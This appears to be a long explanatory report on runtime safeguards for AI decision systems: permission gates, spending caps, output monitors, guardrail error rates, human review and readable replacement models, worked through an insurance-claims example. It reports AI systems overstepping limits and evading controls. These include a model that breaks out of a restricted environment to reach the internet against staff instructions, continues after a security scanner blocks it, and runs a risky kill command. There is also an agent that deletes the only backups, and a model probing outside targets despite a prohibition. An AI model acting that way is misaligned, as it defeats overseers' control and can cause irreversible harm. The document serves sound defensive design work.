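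A *permission list*, the most basic gate, might allow the model to read claims and policies and propose payments, but not to change a customer's bank details or delete a file. A *spending cap* limits how much the permitted actions can cost. If the gate allows at most £5,000 per payment and 200 automatic payments a day, the system can automatically pay out at most £1 million a day, even if the model follows instructions hidden in a forged invoice or changes overnight without notice.

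That bound is loose, because it allows a day's payments to reach ten times the normal total. About 330 claims arrive each day, and if half of them lead to automatic payments averaging £600, a normal day costs about £100,000. A further cap of £150,000 on the daily total would limit the possible loss to that sum, but it would also delay valid payments on the day after a storm.

A cap must cover every way money can leave. A model can stay under a per-payment limit by splitting a £12,000 claim into three payments of £4,000, so the insurer also needs limits per claim and per recipient. The cap has to be in the payment software because the model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, GPT-6 Astra occasionally went after outside targets even when its instructions prohibited using the internet.

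The cap limits only payments, so it does not limit wrongful refusals, delays, misleading letters or the disclosure of a customer's medical details. The insurer can prevent automatic refusals by allowing the system only to pay a claim or refer it to staff. If the model would have refused 1,500 claims a month, staff now have to decide those claims, and the rule works only if they do more than copy the model's suggestion.

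Permission lists also fail when a permitted action is wrong in context. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an invented case in which an AI agent must free disk space on a database system. It finds a backup folder called "active", takes the name to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the contents, which are the only copies the company could use to restore its data. The command was valid, and the agent had permission to run it. The paper, which describes the approach of He and Yu's own product, concludes that other AI models should review such actions. A simpler gate that moved deleted files to an archive for 30 days would also have prevented the loss. The insurer can similarly hold payments to new bank accounts for a day.

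In office work, reversible actions are the closest equivalent to the Simplex condition, because the fallback can still repair their effects. But nobody can recall a customer's medical file once it has gone to the wrong address, so the insurer might require a person to approve any file before it leaves the company. He and Yu warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve carelessly, which is a reason to require approval only for actions that staff could not undo.

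*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) sets levels of authority for language models that advise the operators of chemical plants. At the lowest level the model may only advise, at the next it may propose limited corrections for a person to approve, and at the highest it may propose actions within fixed operating limits. Poor evidence can reduce the model's authority, but the model cannot increase it by claiming that a broader action is necessary. The benchmark accepts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid answers. It assesses the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, because a model may correctly identify a cooling failure and then recommend a step that breaks procedure. *ADMITBench* tests recorded proposals for two types of plant equipment and does not control a live plant, so it offers a way to design levels of authority but no evidence that they prevent accidents.

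### Replacing the system inside the wrapper

If the safety argument concerns only the gate, an organisation should be able to replace the model without repeating the argument, which would help a customer whose vendor retires models every year. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this holds in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. The paper is a draft, but its main proof is short and easy to follow.

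They begin with a common type of gate for which it does not hold. Suppose the insurer's gate uses a statistical test to judge each proposed payment, and wrongly approves 5% of improper ones. When it rejects a payment, the model rewrites the justification and tries again. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that an improper payment gets through within *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*

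which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. The model does not have to be malicious, because agents routinely retry after a rejection or generate several candidates and use one that passes. If the test makes the same error every time, retrying adds nothing and the risk remains 5%. In the worst case the chances simply add up, and ten attempts carry a 50% risk. A 5% error rate per proposal therefore does not tell the insurer how often improper payments will go through, and a new model that retries more often can raise the number without any change to the gate.

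The remedy is to work out the whole set of allowed actions without relying on the model's proposal. The insurer's gate could use the policy database and its own payment records to calculate the most it may still pay on a claim, and to which account. It would release any payment within those limits and reject all others, however many times the model proposed them. Wan and colleagues prove that, against the worst possible model, the chance of an unsafe action going through equals the chance that the allowed set contains one. An action is unsafe here if it breaks the limits or leaves the fallback unable to recover.

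Over a whole period of use, they give this bound:

chance of any violation ≤ Γ + Σε + η

Γ is the chance that the true situation is ever outside the range that the gate allows for. Each ε is the chance that the gate miscalculates the allowed set in one decision, and Σε is their sum. η is the chance that the original safety case, including the case for the fallback, was wrong. If the gate only does fixed arithmetic, every ε is zero, so with Γ at 1% and η at 0.5% the total is 1.5% for any model. If the gate instead uses a statistical test with an ε of 0.01%, 10,000 decisions in a month add 100 percentage points, which makes the bound worthless. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend fixed calculations for the gate and statistics only for estimating the situation.

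The bound also holds only if the model cannot bypass the gate. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the neural network runs in a separate part of the computer with no access to the motor. The insurer would need to ensure that only the gate has the password for the bank.

A bypass can be less obvious than a stray password. Wan and colleagues warn against any rule that waives the check when the model reports high confidence. The insurer's software has such a rule: it pays claims automatically above a certain confidence score. If a new model scored every claim above that threshold, the software would pay them all without a check. The same problem arises if the gate compares a payment with the model's own summary of the policy instead of the policy database.

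Nesti and colleagues' rover has a similar dependence. They made the safety zones at its sides small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They considered this safe because their network cannot command more than 1 metre a second. The rover completed its run even with the speed doubled, but anyone who installed a faster network would have to recheck the side zones.

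Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, are more cautious about replacement. They want a safety component separate from the system that proposes actions, so that an organisation can correct it with small updates and withdraw any that go wrong. But they expect faults where the two components meet, especially when they run different versions, and recommend monitoring the safety component's accuracy for changes. Their disagreement with Wan and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the safety component they have in mind may itself be a trained model. Its scores may become unreliable when a new system makes proposals unlike those the safety component was trained on, a problem that a payment cap does not have.

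Even a sound gate protects only safety. A poor replacement will propose more payments that the gate rejects, which will lengthen the queue at the claims desk. Wan and colleagues also cover only a single gate. An insurer with separate gates for payments, letters and customer records would have to work out how the risks combine.

### When no rule or fallback is available

The insurer wants the system to pay only valid claims, but nobody can write that as a rule. It can write "pay no more than the policy limit, and only to the registered account", but a payment can satisfy that rule and still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe the same difficulty with "maintain a safe distance", which has no exact meaning until somebody specifies the conditions. They suggest having language models draft rules from regulations and incident reports, and having people and formal tools check the drafts. This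 is a research proposal, and they offer no results for it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that organisations should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and constrain them with external guards, because making the models trustworthy is intractable. They concede that correct behaviour is hard to specify or check for general-purpose language-model agents. They therefore allow the guard to use AI too, provided it is different from the main system and demonstrably more reliable. An AI guard may be the only way to judge whether a letter is misleading, but it brings back the statistical errors that fixed rules avoid. Fixed rules are best suited to preventing harm from actions that software can count or block, such as payments, deletions and file access.

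A rule can also be correct and still receive false information. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian missing from a vehicle's internal map, where every later check may be valid for the map and wrong for the street. Wan and colleagues put a limit on what any gate can do about this. Suppose that a payment is right if an invoice is genuine and wrong if it is forged. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

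where α is the chance that the gate pays the forged invoice and β the chance that it blocks the genuine one. δ measures how far the gate's information differs between the two cases, from 0 for no difference to 1 for a complete one. If a forgery looks exactly like a real invoice, δ is 0, and a gate that pays 95% of genuine invoices will also pay at least 95% of such forgeries.

The insurer could accept invoices only when a registered garage sends them directly, which would remove most of the doubtful cases. It could limit the gate to actions that are acceptable whether or not the invoice is genuine, such as a small advance it can afford to lose. Or it could pass doubtful invoices to staff, who can phone the garage.

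This last response assumes that the fallback exists. A rover can stop almost anywhere, but an aircraft cannot, and a hospital patient waiting for approval of urgent surgery may be harmed if the claims system pauses. The insurer's staff can serve as a fallback only while they have the time and skill. If they can decide 60 claims a day and the gate suddenly sends them all 330, the backlog grows by 270 a day. The insurer therefore has to account for the size of the claims desk when it sets the gate's limits, and it may need a reserve, such as the old system during a changeover.

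### Letting the wrapper and the system cooperate

A gate that intervenes too often makes the system inside it useless. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues tried to reduce needless interventions in a simulated self-driving car. In an earlier design by some of the same researchers, a simple laser-based detector brakes the car whenever the main system misses an obstacle that the detector classifies as dangerous. The detector cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it also brakes for some that are not in the car's way.

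The new design lets the safety program use the main system's lane detection. The researchers placed an obstacle in the next lane, made the main system miss it, and ran each version ten times:

| Version | Runs completed | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|
| Main system alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| Earlier safety design | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
| Cooperative design | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

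No car hit anything in this test. But when the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the main system alone hit it in all ten runs. Cars with either safety design stopped every time, but did not then complete the route.

Using an unverified output in a safety program normally defeats the program's purpose, so Bansal and colleagues allow it only when the output comes from a function that neither feeds into the protected function nor depends on it. They consider lane detection independent of obstacle detection. A step that prepares data for the obstacle detector would not qualify, because one fault there could disable both the detector and the safety program.

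Cooperation also raises the accident risk when lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. In an invented example, a lane fault alone causes an accident 10% of the time, an unguarded missed obstacle causes one 50% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the safety program 50% of the time. If both faults occur, Bansal and colleagues' formulas give an accident risk of 10% with the earlier design, 32.5% with the cooperative one and 55% with no safety program. Bansal and colleagues accept the higher risk because neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails.

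The claim that the two outputs are independent is questionable, because both come from one end-to-end model, and glare or an unusual road might disrupt both at once. The experiments could not reveal this because they assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles.

The safety program can also report to the main system which limit it has broken and request a new plan before braking. In a separate simulator whose planner could use such messages, the car completed 29 of 39 runs. Retrying is safe here because the design assumes that the check never approves an unsafe plan. If the check were a statistical test, each new attempt might add to the risk.

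The insurer could easily copy this part. When its gate rejects a payment, it can report, for instance, that the amount is £300 over the policy limit and let the model submit a corrected one. Using the model's outputs inside the gate is riskier. If the gate applied a higher cap to claims that the model labels as storm damage, a single misreading could raise both the payment and the cap that should have stopped it, because the model reads the same documents to choose the label and to decide the payment.

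## Wrappers that check each output

The insurer's gate cannot stop a payment for damage the policy excludes if the payment is under the cap and goes to the registered account. The insurer needs a monitor to catch such payments. Monitors make mistakes too, so the insurer has to know how often its monitor is wrong and how staff will handle the payments it flags.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose the insurer adds a second language model that reads the claim, the policy and the first model's decision. Each claim then goes through four steps:

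1. The monitor gives the decision a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be wrong.
2. The software compares the score with a threshold, say 70, and flags the claim if the score is higher.
3. A member of staff, or another system, examines the flagged claim and confirms or changes the decision.
4. The software logs the score, the flag, the final decision and who made it.

Step 1 doesn't require a general-purpose language model. A fixed rule could flag any refusal letter that cites a clause missing from the customer's policy. Many companies use a *guardrail model*, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, to screen the questions a chatbot receives or the answers it gives. A monitor can also judge a series of actions together.

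The log lets the insurer work out later how many flags were genuine. It would also show if a reviewer had confirmed 400 decisions in a row.

The insurer also has to decide whether a flagged payment waits for step 3. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish *control*, which acts before or during an operation to prevent failures, from *oversight*, which mostly finds and repairs them afterwards or works at the level of management. The monitor is part of a control if the payment waits, but part of oversight if the insurer pays at once and staff read the flags on Friday. Oversight is good enough for an overpaid windscreen claim, because the insurer can ask for the money back, but not for a refusal of urgent surgery.

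### How many flags are genuine

Let *p* be the share of decisions that are wrong. The *catch rate* *t* is the share of wrong decisions that the monitor flags, and the *false-alarm rate* *f* is the share of correct decisions that it flags. The share of flags that are genuine is then

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The insurer makes 10,000 decisions a month, of which about 100 are wrong, so *p* is 1%. With a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor flags 80 of the 100 wrong decisions and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones. Staff receive 575 flags, and 14% of them are genuine. The share is low because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even a 5% false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than genuine ones.

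The monitor misses 20 errors. If reviewers correct 70% of the 80 errors it flags, they fix 56 and let 24 through, so 44 wrong decisions remain each month. The error rate falls from 1% to 0.44%, a useful reduction of 56%, but well below the monitor's 80% catch rate.

A higher threshold produces fewer flags and misses more errors. Suppose that at a threshold of 85 the catch rate falls to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 1%. Staff would then read 159 flags, 38% of them genuine, and 58 errors would remain after review. At the lower threshold, they would read 416 more flags and correct 14 more errors, or about 30 extra flags for each extra error corrected. The insurer might find that worthwhile for surgery but not for windscreens, and it could set a different threshold for each.

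These calculations need a catch rate, which is hard to measure because nobody knows about the errors the monitor missed. The insurer could run the monitor on the 3,000 decisions its experts have already re-examined, which include 30 known errors. If the monitor flagged 24 of those errors, the estimate would be 80%, but with so few errors the true rate could be roughly 60% to 90%. Reviewing unflagged decisions is slow because only 20 of the 9,425 are wrong, so a random sample of 1,000 would turn up about two errors.

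### Measured error rates of guardrail models

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guardrail models on prompts, written reasoning and final answers from 5,000 exchanges with language models. The guardrail models differed greatly in the kind of mistake they made. Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's LlamaGuard-2 had much higher false-alarm rates (the share of safe text wrongly blocked) than miss rates (the share of unsafe text let through). LlamaGuard-4, OpenAI's GPTSafeGuard and some others had higher miss rates than false-alarm rates. Fourteen of the models did best on prompts and worst on written reasoning.

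*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on 1,100 medical questions to which a detailed answer could cause serious harm, and on 1,000 harmless questions from a medical licensing exam. The table gives error rates for the two guardrail models that *TRACE* singles out as the best balanced, followed by two of the filters from the medical test. The last column shows the result of the formula above for each pair of rates, with the insurer's 1% as the share of bad cases.

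| Text checked | Guardrail model | Unsafe cases missed | Safe cases flagged | Genuine flags at 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | PolyGuard-8B | 9.6% | 9.1% | 9% |
| Final answers | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.6% | 14.8% | 6% |
| Written reasoning | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 13.7% | 15.8% | 5% |
| Medical questions | Llama-Guard-3-1B | 1.4% | 7.4% | 12% |
| Medical questions | OpenAI moderation | 54.0% | 0.2% | 70% |

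In *TRACE* itself, 83% of YuFeng-XGuard's flags on final answers were genuine, because 45% of the answers were unsafe. With the same error rates and 1% unsafe cases, the figure drops to 6%. A buyer who sees "83% precision" in a brochure should therefore ask how many bad cases the test contained. OpenAI's filter shows how to keep most flags genuine when errors are rare, but it does so by missing more than half of the harmful questions. (An appendix to the medical paper gives slightly lower false-alarm rates, 6.4% for Llama Guard and 0.1% for OpenAI's filter.)

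Neither test involved insurance claims, and results on one kind of text may not hold for another. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, compare guardrail models by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. One small model scored 87 on prompts like those in its training data and 55 on a different collection. Some of that drop may have come from a different share of unsafe prompts in the second collection, which also affects F1. Either way, the insurer cannot assume that a published score applies to water damage claims.

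The correct answers in *TRACE* are also less certain than its precise scores suggest, because three language models set most of the labels by majority vote. A guardrail model that shares their blind spots would score too well. The flags also came with little usable explanation. Only four of the 18 guardrail models explain their judgements, and when Wu and colleagues compared the passages these four cited with the actual evidence, the best overlap score was about 15 out of 100. A reviewer would often have to read the whole file to find the problem.

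#### A filter that made refusals worse

Li and colleagues also tested a filter that blocked questions before they reached the model. Without a filter, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the harmful questions. With Llama Guard as the filter, this fell to 0.1%, or from about 18 unsafe answers to one. But the score for "safe helpfulness", which measures whether answers withhold harmful detail while still offering suitable guidance, fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. People received a standard rejection from the filter, whereas the model alone had usually declined and told them where to get help.

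The collapse partly reflects the scoring, which gives a bare rejection a zero for helpfulness. A separate score for whether refusals withheld the harmful content rose slightly, from 98.1 to 99.8. A better-written standard message might recover some of the loss. The filter prevented about 17 unsafe answers but also replaced roughly a thousand good refusals with poor ones. The trade-off looks much better for Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the same filter cut the share of questions that got unsafe answers from 38.9% to 0.1%.

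If a claim describes an overdose, the insurer's filter might block the file as unsafe, and the family would get a form letter instead of a decision. If the filter sent blocked files to the claims desk, a person could answer those claims.

### Why a second checker may add little

Because the monitor misses 20 errors, a second one may be worth adding. If the second monitor also catches 80% of errors, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it catches 16 of the 20 and leaves 4. But different models often make mistakes on the same claims. If the second monitor catches only half of what the first missed, 10 errors remain unflagged.

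The second monitor also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs, independently of the first monitor, it adds about 470 false alarms to the existing 495. Reviewers would read about 480 extra flags to find 10 more errors. If they correct 70% of those 10, the number of uncorrected errors falls from 44 to 37. The insurer would do better to help its reviewers correct 85% of the errors they already see, which would leave 32.

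Several studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size where they had that information. Buying the best model from a rival vendor is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears.

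An insurer most needs to know how often two models go wrong on the same claims when it has the second model decide each claim afresh and flags only disagreements. If both models calculate the same wrong payment, no flag appears. When the choice is only between paying and refusing, two wrong answers always match, so the check misses every claim that both models get wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The measure of independence is

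*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail together. With nine judges and a *φ* of 0.391, *n* is 2.18, so the panel was worth about two independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise *n* above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

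A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

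Kohli's test may exaggerate the problem for the insurer. A third of the items were chosen from those that people disagreed about most. If all nine models preferred a defensible minority reading, that would count as a shared error. A payment on an expired policy is less open to interpretation. But Kohli found almost the same independence, 2.0, on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

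*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result, with a panel of ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. It also suggests that variety helps, since two judges that differed only in their training's random seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), another team's experiment with monitors for AI agents also found that varying the monitors improved detection more than adding more of them.

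Using a different model is better than running the same one twice, but a check that draws on different information should help more. A database query can establish that a policy had lapsed, however two language models interpreted the wording. A phone call to the garage can expose a forged invoice that would fool any reader of the documents. If the insurer tries a second model, it should judge that model by how many of the first monitor's known misses it catches, not by its overall score.

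Kim and colleagues found another problem with using a model to grade other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models. An insurer that used last year's model to monitor this year's would get false alarms on claims where the new model was right and the old one would have been wrong.

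### What human reviewers can and cannot do

The reviewer in step 3 opens a flagged claim and sees a computer's decision with a fluent explanation attached. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept such a suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it. The flag should make the reviewer more careful, but 86% of the insurer's flags are false alarms, so a reviewer who confirmed every flagged decision without reading it would usually be right.

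Manheim and Homewood distinguish a human *in the loop*, who has to approve an action, from one *on the loop*, who watches and can step in, and one *after the loop*, who reviews past decisions. They warn that the first arrangement can give only the appearance of oversight if the person's job is to approve the computer's decisions and nobody designed the process to respect a different judgement. The failures they list include alert fatigue, boredom and fading skills.

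In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded from the available research that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that the promise of human review makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and shifts attention away from whether they should use them. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of review works before they rely on it.

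Human review of each output does work in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, examined an American child-welfare hotline whose staff saw a computer-generated risk score when deciding which calls to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

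The hotline example is compatible with Green's objection, which was to requiring review without evidence. It also suggests that reviewers need their own grounds for doubting a model's output. The hotline staff had these because they had heard the call, which the score did not take into account. A reviewer at the insurer who reads only the documents given to the model has much less to go on. It would help to let reviewers phone the customer or the garage, and to have them record a first opinion before seeing the model's decision, at least on the most serious claims.

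Reviewers also need enough time. At 15 minutes each, 575 flags take about 144 hours a month, close to a full-time job. If a manager allows only five minutes per flag, the work takes 48 hours, but the 70% correction rate will probably fall. Reviewers need the authority to change a decision without being penalised for slowing down the queue. If an insurer measures them by confirmed claims per hour, they have an incentive to agree with the model.

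Manheim and Homewood combine these factors in a simple measure, coverage × detection × remediation. The insurer's monitor covers every claim and detects 80% of errors, and reviewers fix 70% of those, so the wrapper removes 1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of errors, which matches the 44 left over. If the monitor could not read handwritten claims, and these contained a tenth of the errors, coverage would fall to 0.9 and the result to about 50%.

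The insurer can estimate the last factor by planting known errors among the flags. If reviewers corrected 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56 to 81%. The planted cases should also show which kinds of error reviewers miss. Manheim and Homewood point out that a further review can catch what a tired person overlooked, but not a failure that none of the reviewers understands well enough to recognise.

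### Monitoring a series of actions

Checking one output at a time works poorly for agents that carry out long tasks. The insurer's agent might look up a customer's file, update the contact address, approve a small claim and send a confirmation to the new address. Each step is routine for staff, but the whole sequence could be a fraudster taking over an account.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the instructions for the public contest it was working on were to submit them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, then submitted its results on GitHub. In another case, it tried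 to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and carried on after a security scanner blocked its first attempt.

OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reads the whole series of actions and looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews the session and may let it continue if the alarm was false.

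To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that everything they missed was low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention by the time of the report, several weeks later.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot repeat the insurer's calculation for its monitor. The company acknowledges that the model did not always attempt the same misbehaviour in the replay, so the comparison is less exact. Its severity ratings are also questionable. One "low-severity" miss was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI also retrained the model, so the quiet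 weeks afterwards don't show how much the monitor contributed. More generally, catch rates measured on ordinary errors may not hold for a system that behaves differently when observed.

OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has been adjusting it to interrupt people less, evidently because false alarms were a nuisance. Its users were staff who knew what they had asked the model to do, so they could judge a paused session quickly. The insurer's reviewers would be looking at a stranger's claim, so they would need a readable record of every action the agent had taken.

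OpenAI could also pause the model because its use was still limited. An insurer that paused its agent would need its fallback ready and would have to deal with work the agent had left half done. If the monitor stops a session after the agent has changed an address but before it has paid the claim, someone has to know whether to change the address back.

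## Building a replacement that is easier to audit

Gates and monitors leave the opaque model in place, and another rented language model would be just as opaque. A replacement makes auditing easier only if staff can see how it reaches a decision. Models like that already exist for some kinds of decision.

### Models that people can read

Many companies keep an opaque model and fit a second, simpler model to explain it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that such an explanation cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, the company could discard the original and use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the company doesn't know which cases those are. She argues that organisations making decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment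 should use a model whose own calculations a person can follow.

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
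2. If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. If the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defence lawyer can see at once that it predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, and a court could delete that rule and measure the effect.

The rules look handwritten, but a program called CORELS chose them by finding the list with the lowest value of

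share of past cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

With *λ* at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. This kind of search is hard in general, though CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data.

A points table works in a similar way. Rudin reproduces one that predicts arrest within three years of release. It adds points for earlier arrests and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts one for release at 40 or older. With no earlier arrests, a person released at 45 scores −1, a risk of 11.9%, and a person released at 20 scores 1, a risk of 50%. The insurer could build such a table from facts such as how late the customer reported the damage and how far the invoice exceeds the estimate. If the insurer refused a claim, the customer could then see which rows counted against them.

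### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for *tabular data*, where each case is a row of meaningful facts such as age or income. Many different models usually predict such data almost equally well, and if this collection of good models, called the *Rashomon set*, is large enough, it probably includes a simple one. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the abundance of good models to noise. If an outcome depends partly on chance, no model can exceed a certain accuracy, and many models get close to it. The paper notes that the effect may be weaker for problems with little noise.

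A 2018 credit-scoring competition supports Rudin's position. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models performed just as well, and one that Rudin had helped to build won a prize. She has an obvious stake in this debate, but the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) disagrees with her, maintaining that more readable models are generally less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes mixed results. Opaque models were only slightly more accurate than readable ones on 16 tasks from drug research, while a study of public-policy uses found no direct trade-off.

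The size of the loss depends heavily on the data. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven tabular datasets, with scores from 0 to 1. The better of two traditional readable models, a decision tree and a weighted sum of the inputs, scored 0.015 below the best opaque model on one dataset and 0.19 below it on another. The paper's own model, a neural network designed to be readable, never scored more than 0.064 below the best opaque model. However, a claims handler might find it much harder to follow than three rules.

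The insurer also can't know in advance which readable method will suit its data. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 such methods on 216 real datasets. Two were consistently strong at predicting quantities, such as the cost of a repair. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether to pay, no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of a dataset gave little indication of which method would suit it. Methods that search for the smallest set of rules also took much longer to train. Billa and colleagues compared readable methods only with each other, so their results don't settle the dispute about opaque ones. The insurer can settle it for its own claims by trying several methods of each kind, which takes an analyst some weeks.

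Claims also arrive as letters, invoices and photographs, and the case for readable models is much weaker for these. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) accepts that deep neural networks generally perform best where data is plentiful, but says some readable models are competitive on tabular data. For images, Rudin describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs and adding up the similarities. This network was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. A person can see which throat feathers it matched, but not why it rated them as similar. None of Rudin's worked examples is a model that reads text.

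The insurer could have a language model copy facts from each letter into fields, such as the date of the damage and the amount claimed, and then use a points table to decide the claim. How the model extracts the facts would remain opaque, but a clerk can check a date against a letter in seconds, which is far easier than judging whether a refusal was fair.

### Fitting a readable model to the old system

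Readable models can also help the insurer understand the system it wants to replace. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, worked out a method for auditors who have a file of past cases, with scores and eventual outcomes, but no access to the model that produced the scores. They train two readable models on the same cases. The *mimic model* predicts the score that the opaque system gave, and the *outcome model* predicts what really happened. Both are additive, which for the insurer would mean

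prediction = *h*₀ + *h*₁(days late) + *h*₂(amount) + *h*₃(type of damage) + …

Each *h* is a curve that anyone can plot, and the method can add terms for pairs of facts. Subtracting one model's curves from the other's shows where the opaque system gives a fact more or less weight than the outcomes justify.

Tan and colleagues first tested mimic models on scores whose workings they knew. One score for police searches gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for signs of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. From 126,457 records with 40 facts each, the mimic model recovered those points and gave every other fact zero. For a Chicago police score, the mimic model received 16 facts and gave weight only to the eight that the police said they used.

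The method worked less well on COMPAS. The mimic and outcome models showed similar effects for earlier offences but different effects for race, gender, and the youngest and oldest people. But the mimic's typical error was about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and more complex models did no better. Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used facts missing from their data, and devised a test for this. If a missing fact affects both the score and the outcome, the two models' errors should tend to be correlated. The correlation was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they studied.

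A mimic can also agree with the original in almost every case and still work differently. Suppose the insurer's old system refuses claims reported more than 30 days after the damage. Among 10,000 archived claims, 400 were late, 400 came by post, and 380 were both. A mimic that refuses all posted claims and no others disagrees with the old system on only 40 claims, so it matches 99.6% of decisions. If the insurer then closes its postal address, the mimic will stop refusing late claims. Rudin makes this objection to the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a model that included race to COMPAS scores and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS might use only facts that correlate with race, such as criminal history.

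More archived claims of the same kind would not expose the difference. Unlike Tan and colleagues, the insurer can send the old system pairs of invented claims that differ in a single fact. Submitting the same late claim once by post and once online would show which fact matters. The insurer can't test every combination, so the mimic is best used to suggest which pairs to try.

### Old decisions as training data

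A replacement that perfectly mimicked the old system would repeat all its mistakes, and the insurer is likely to build something close to that by accident. Its archive holds years of claims, each marked "paid" or "refused", and these marks are the obvious choice for *labels*, the answers that a new model learns to reproduce. If the old system misapplied a flood clause, the new one will learn the same error, and a test against past decisions will count it as correct.

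Using real outcomes as labels avoids this only where outcomes exist. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. D'Amour (2025) explains in the commentary *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem.

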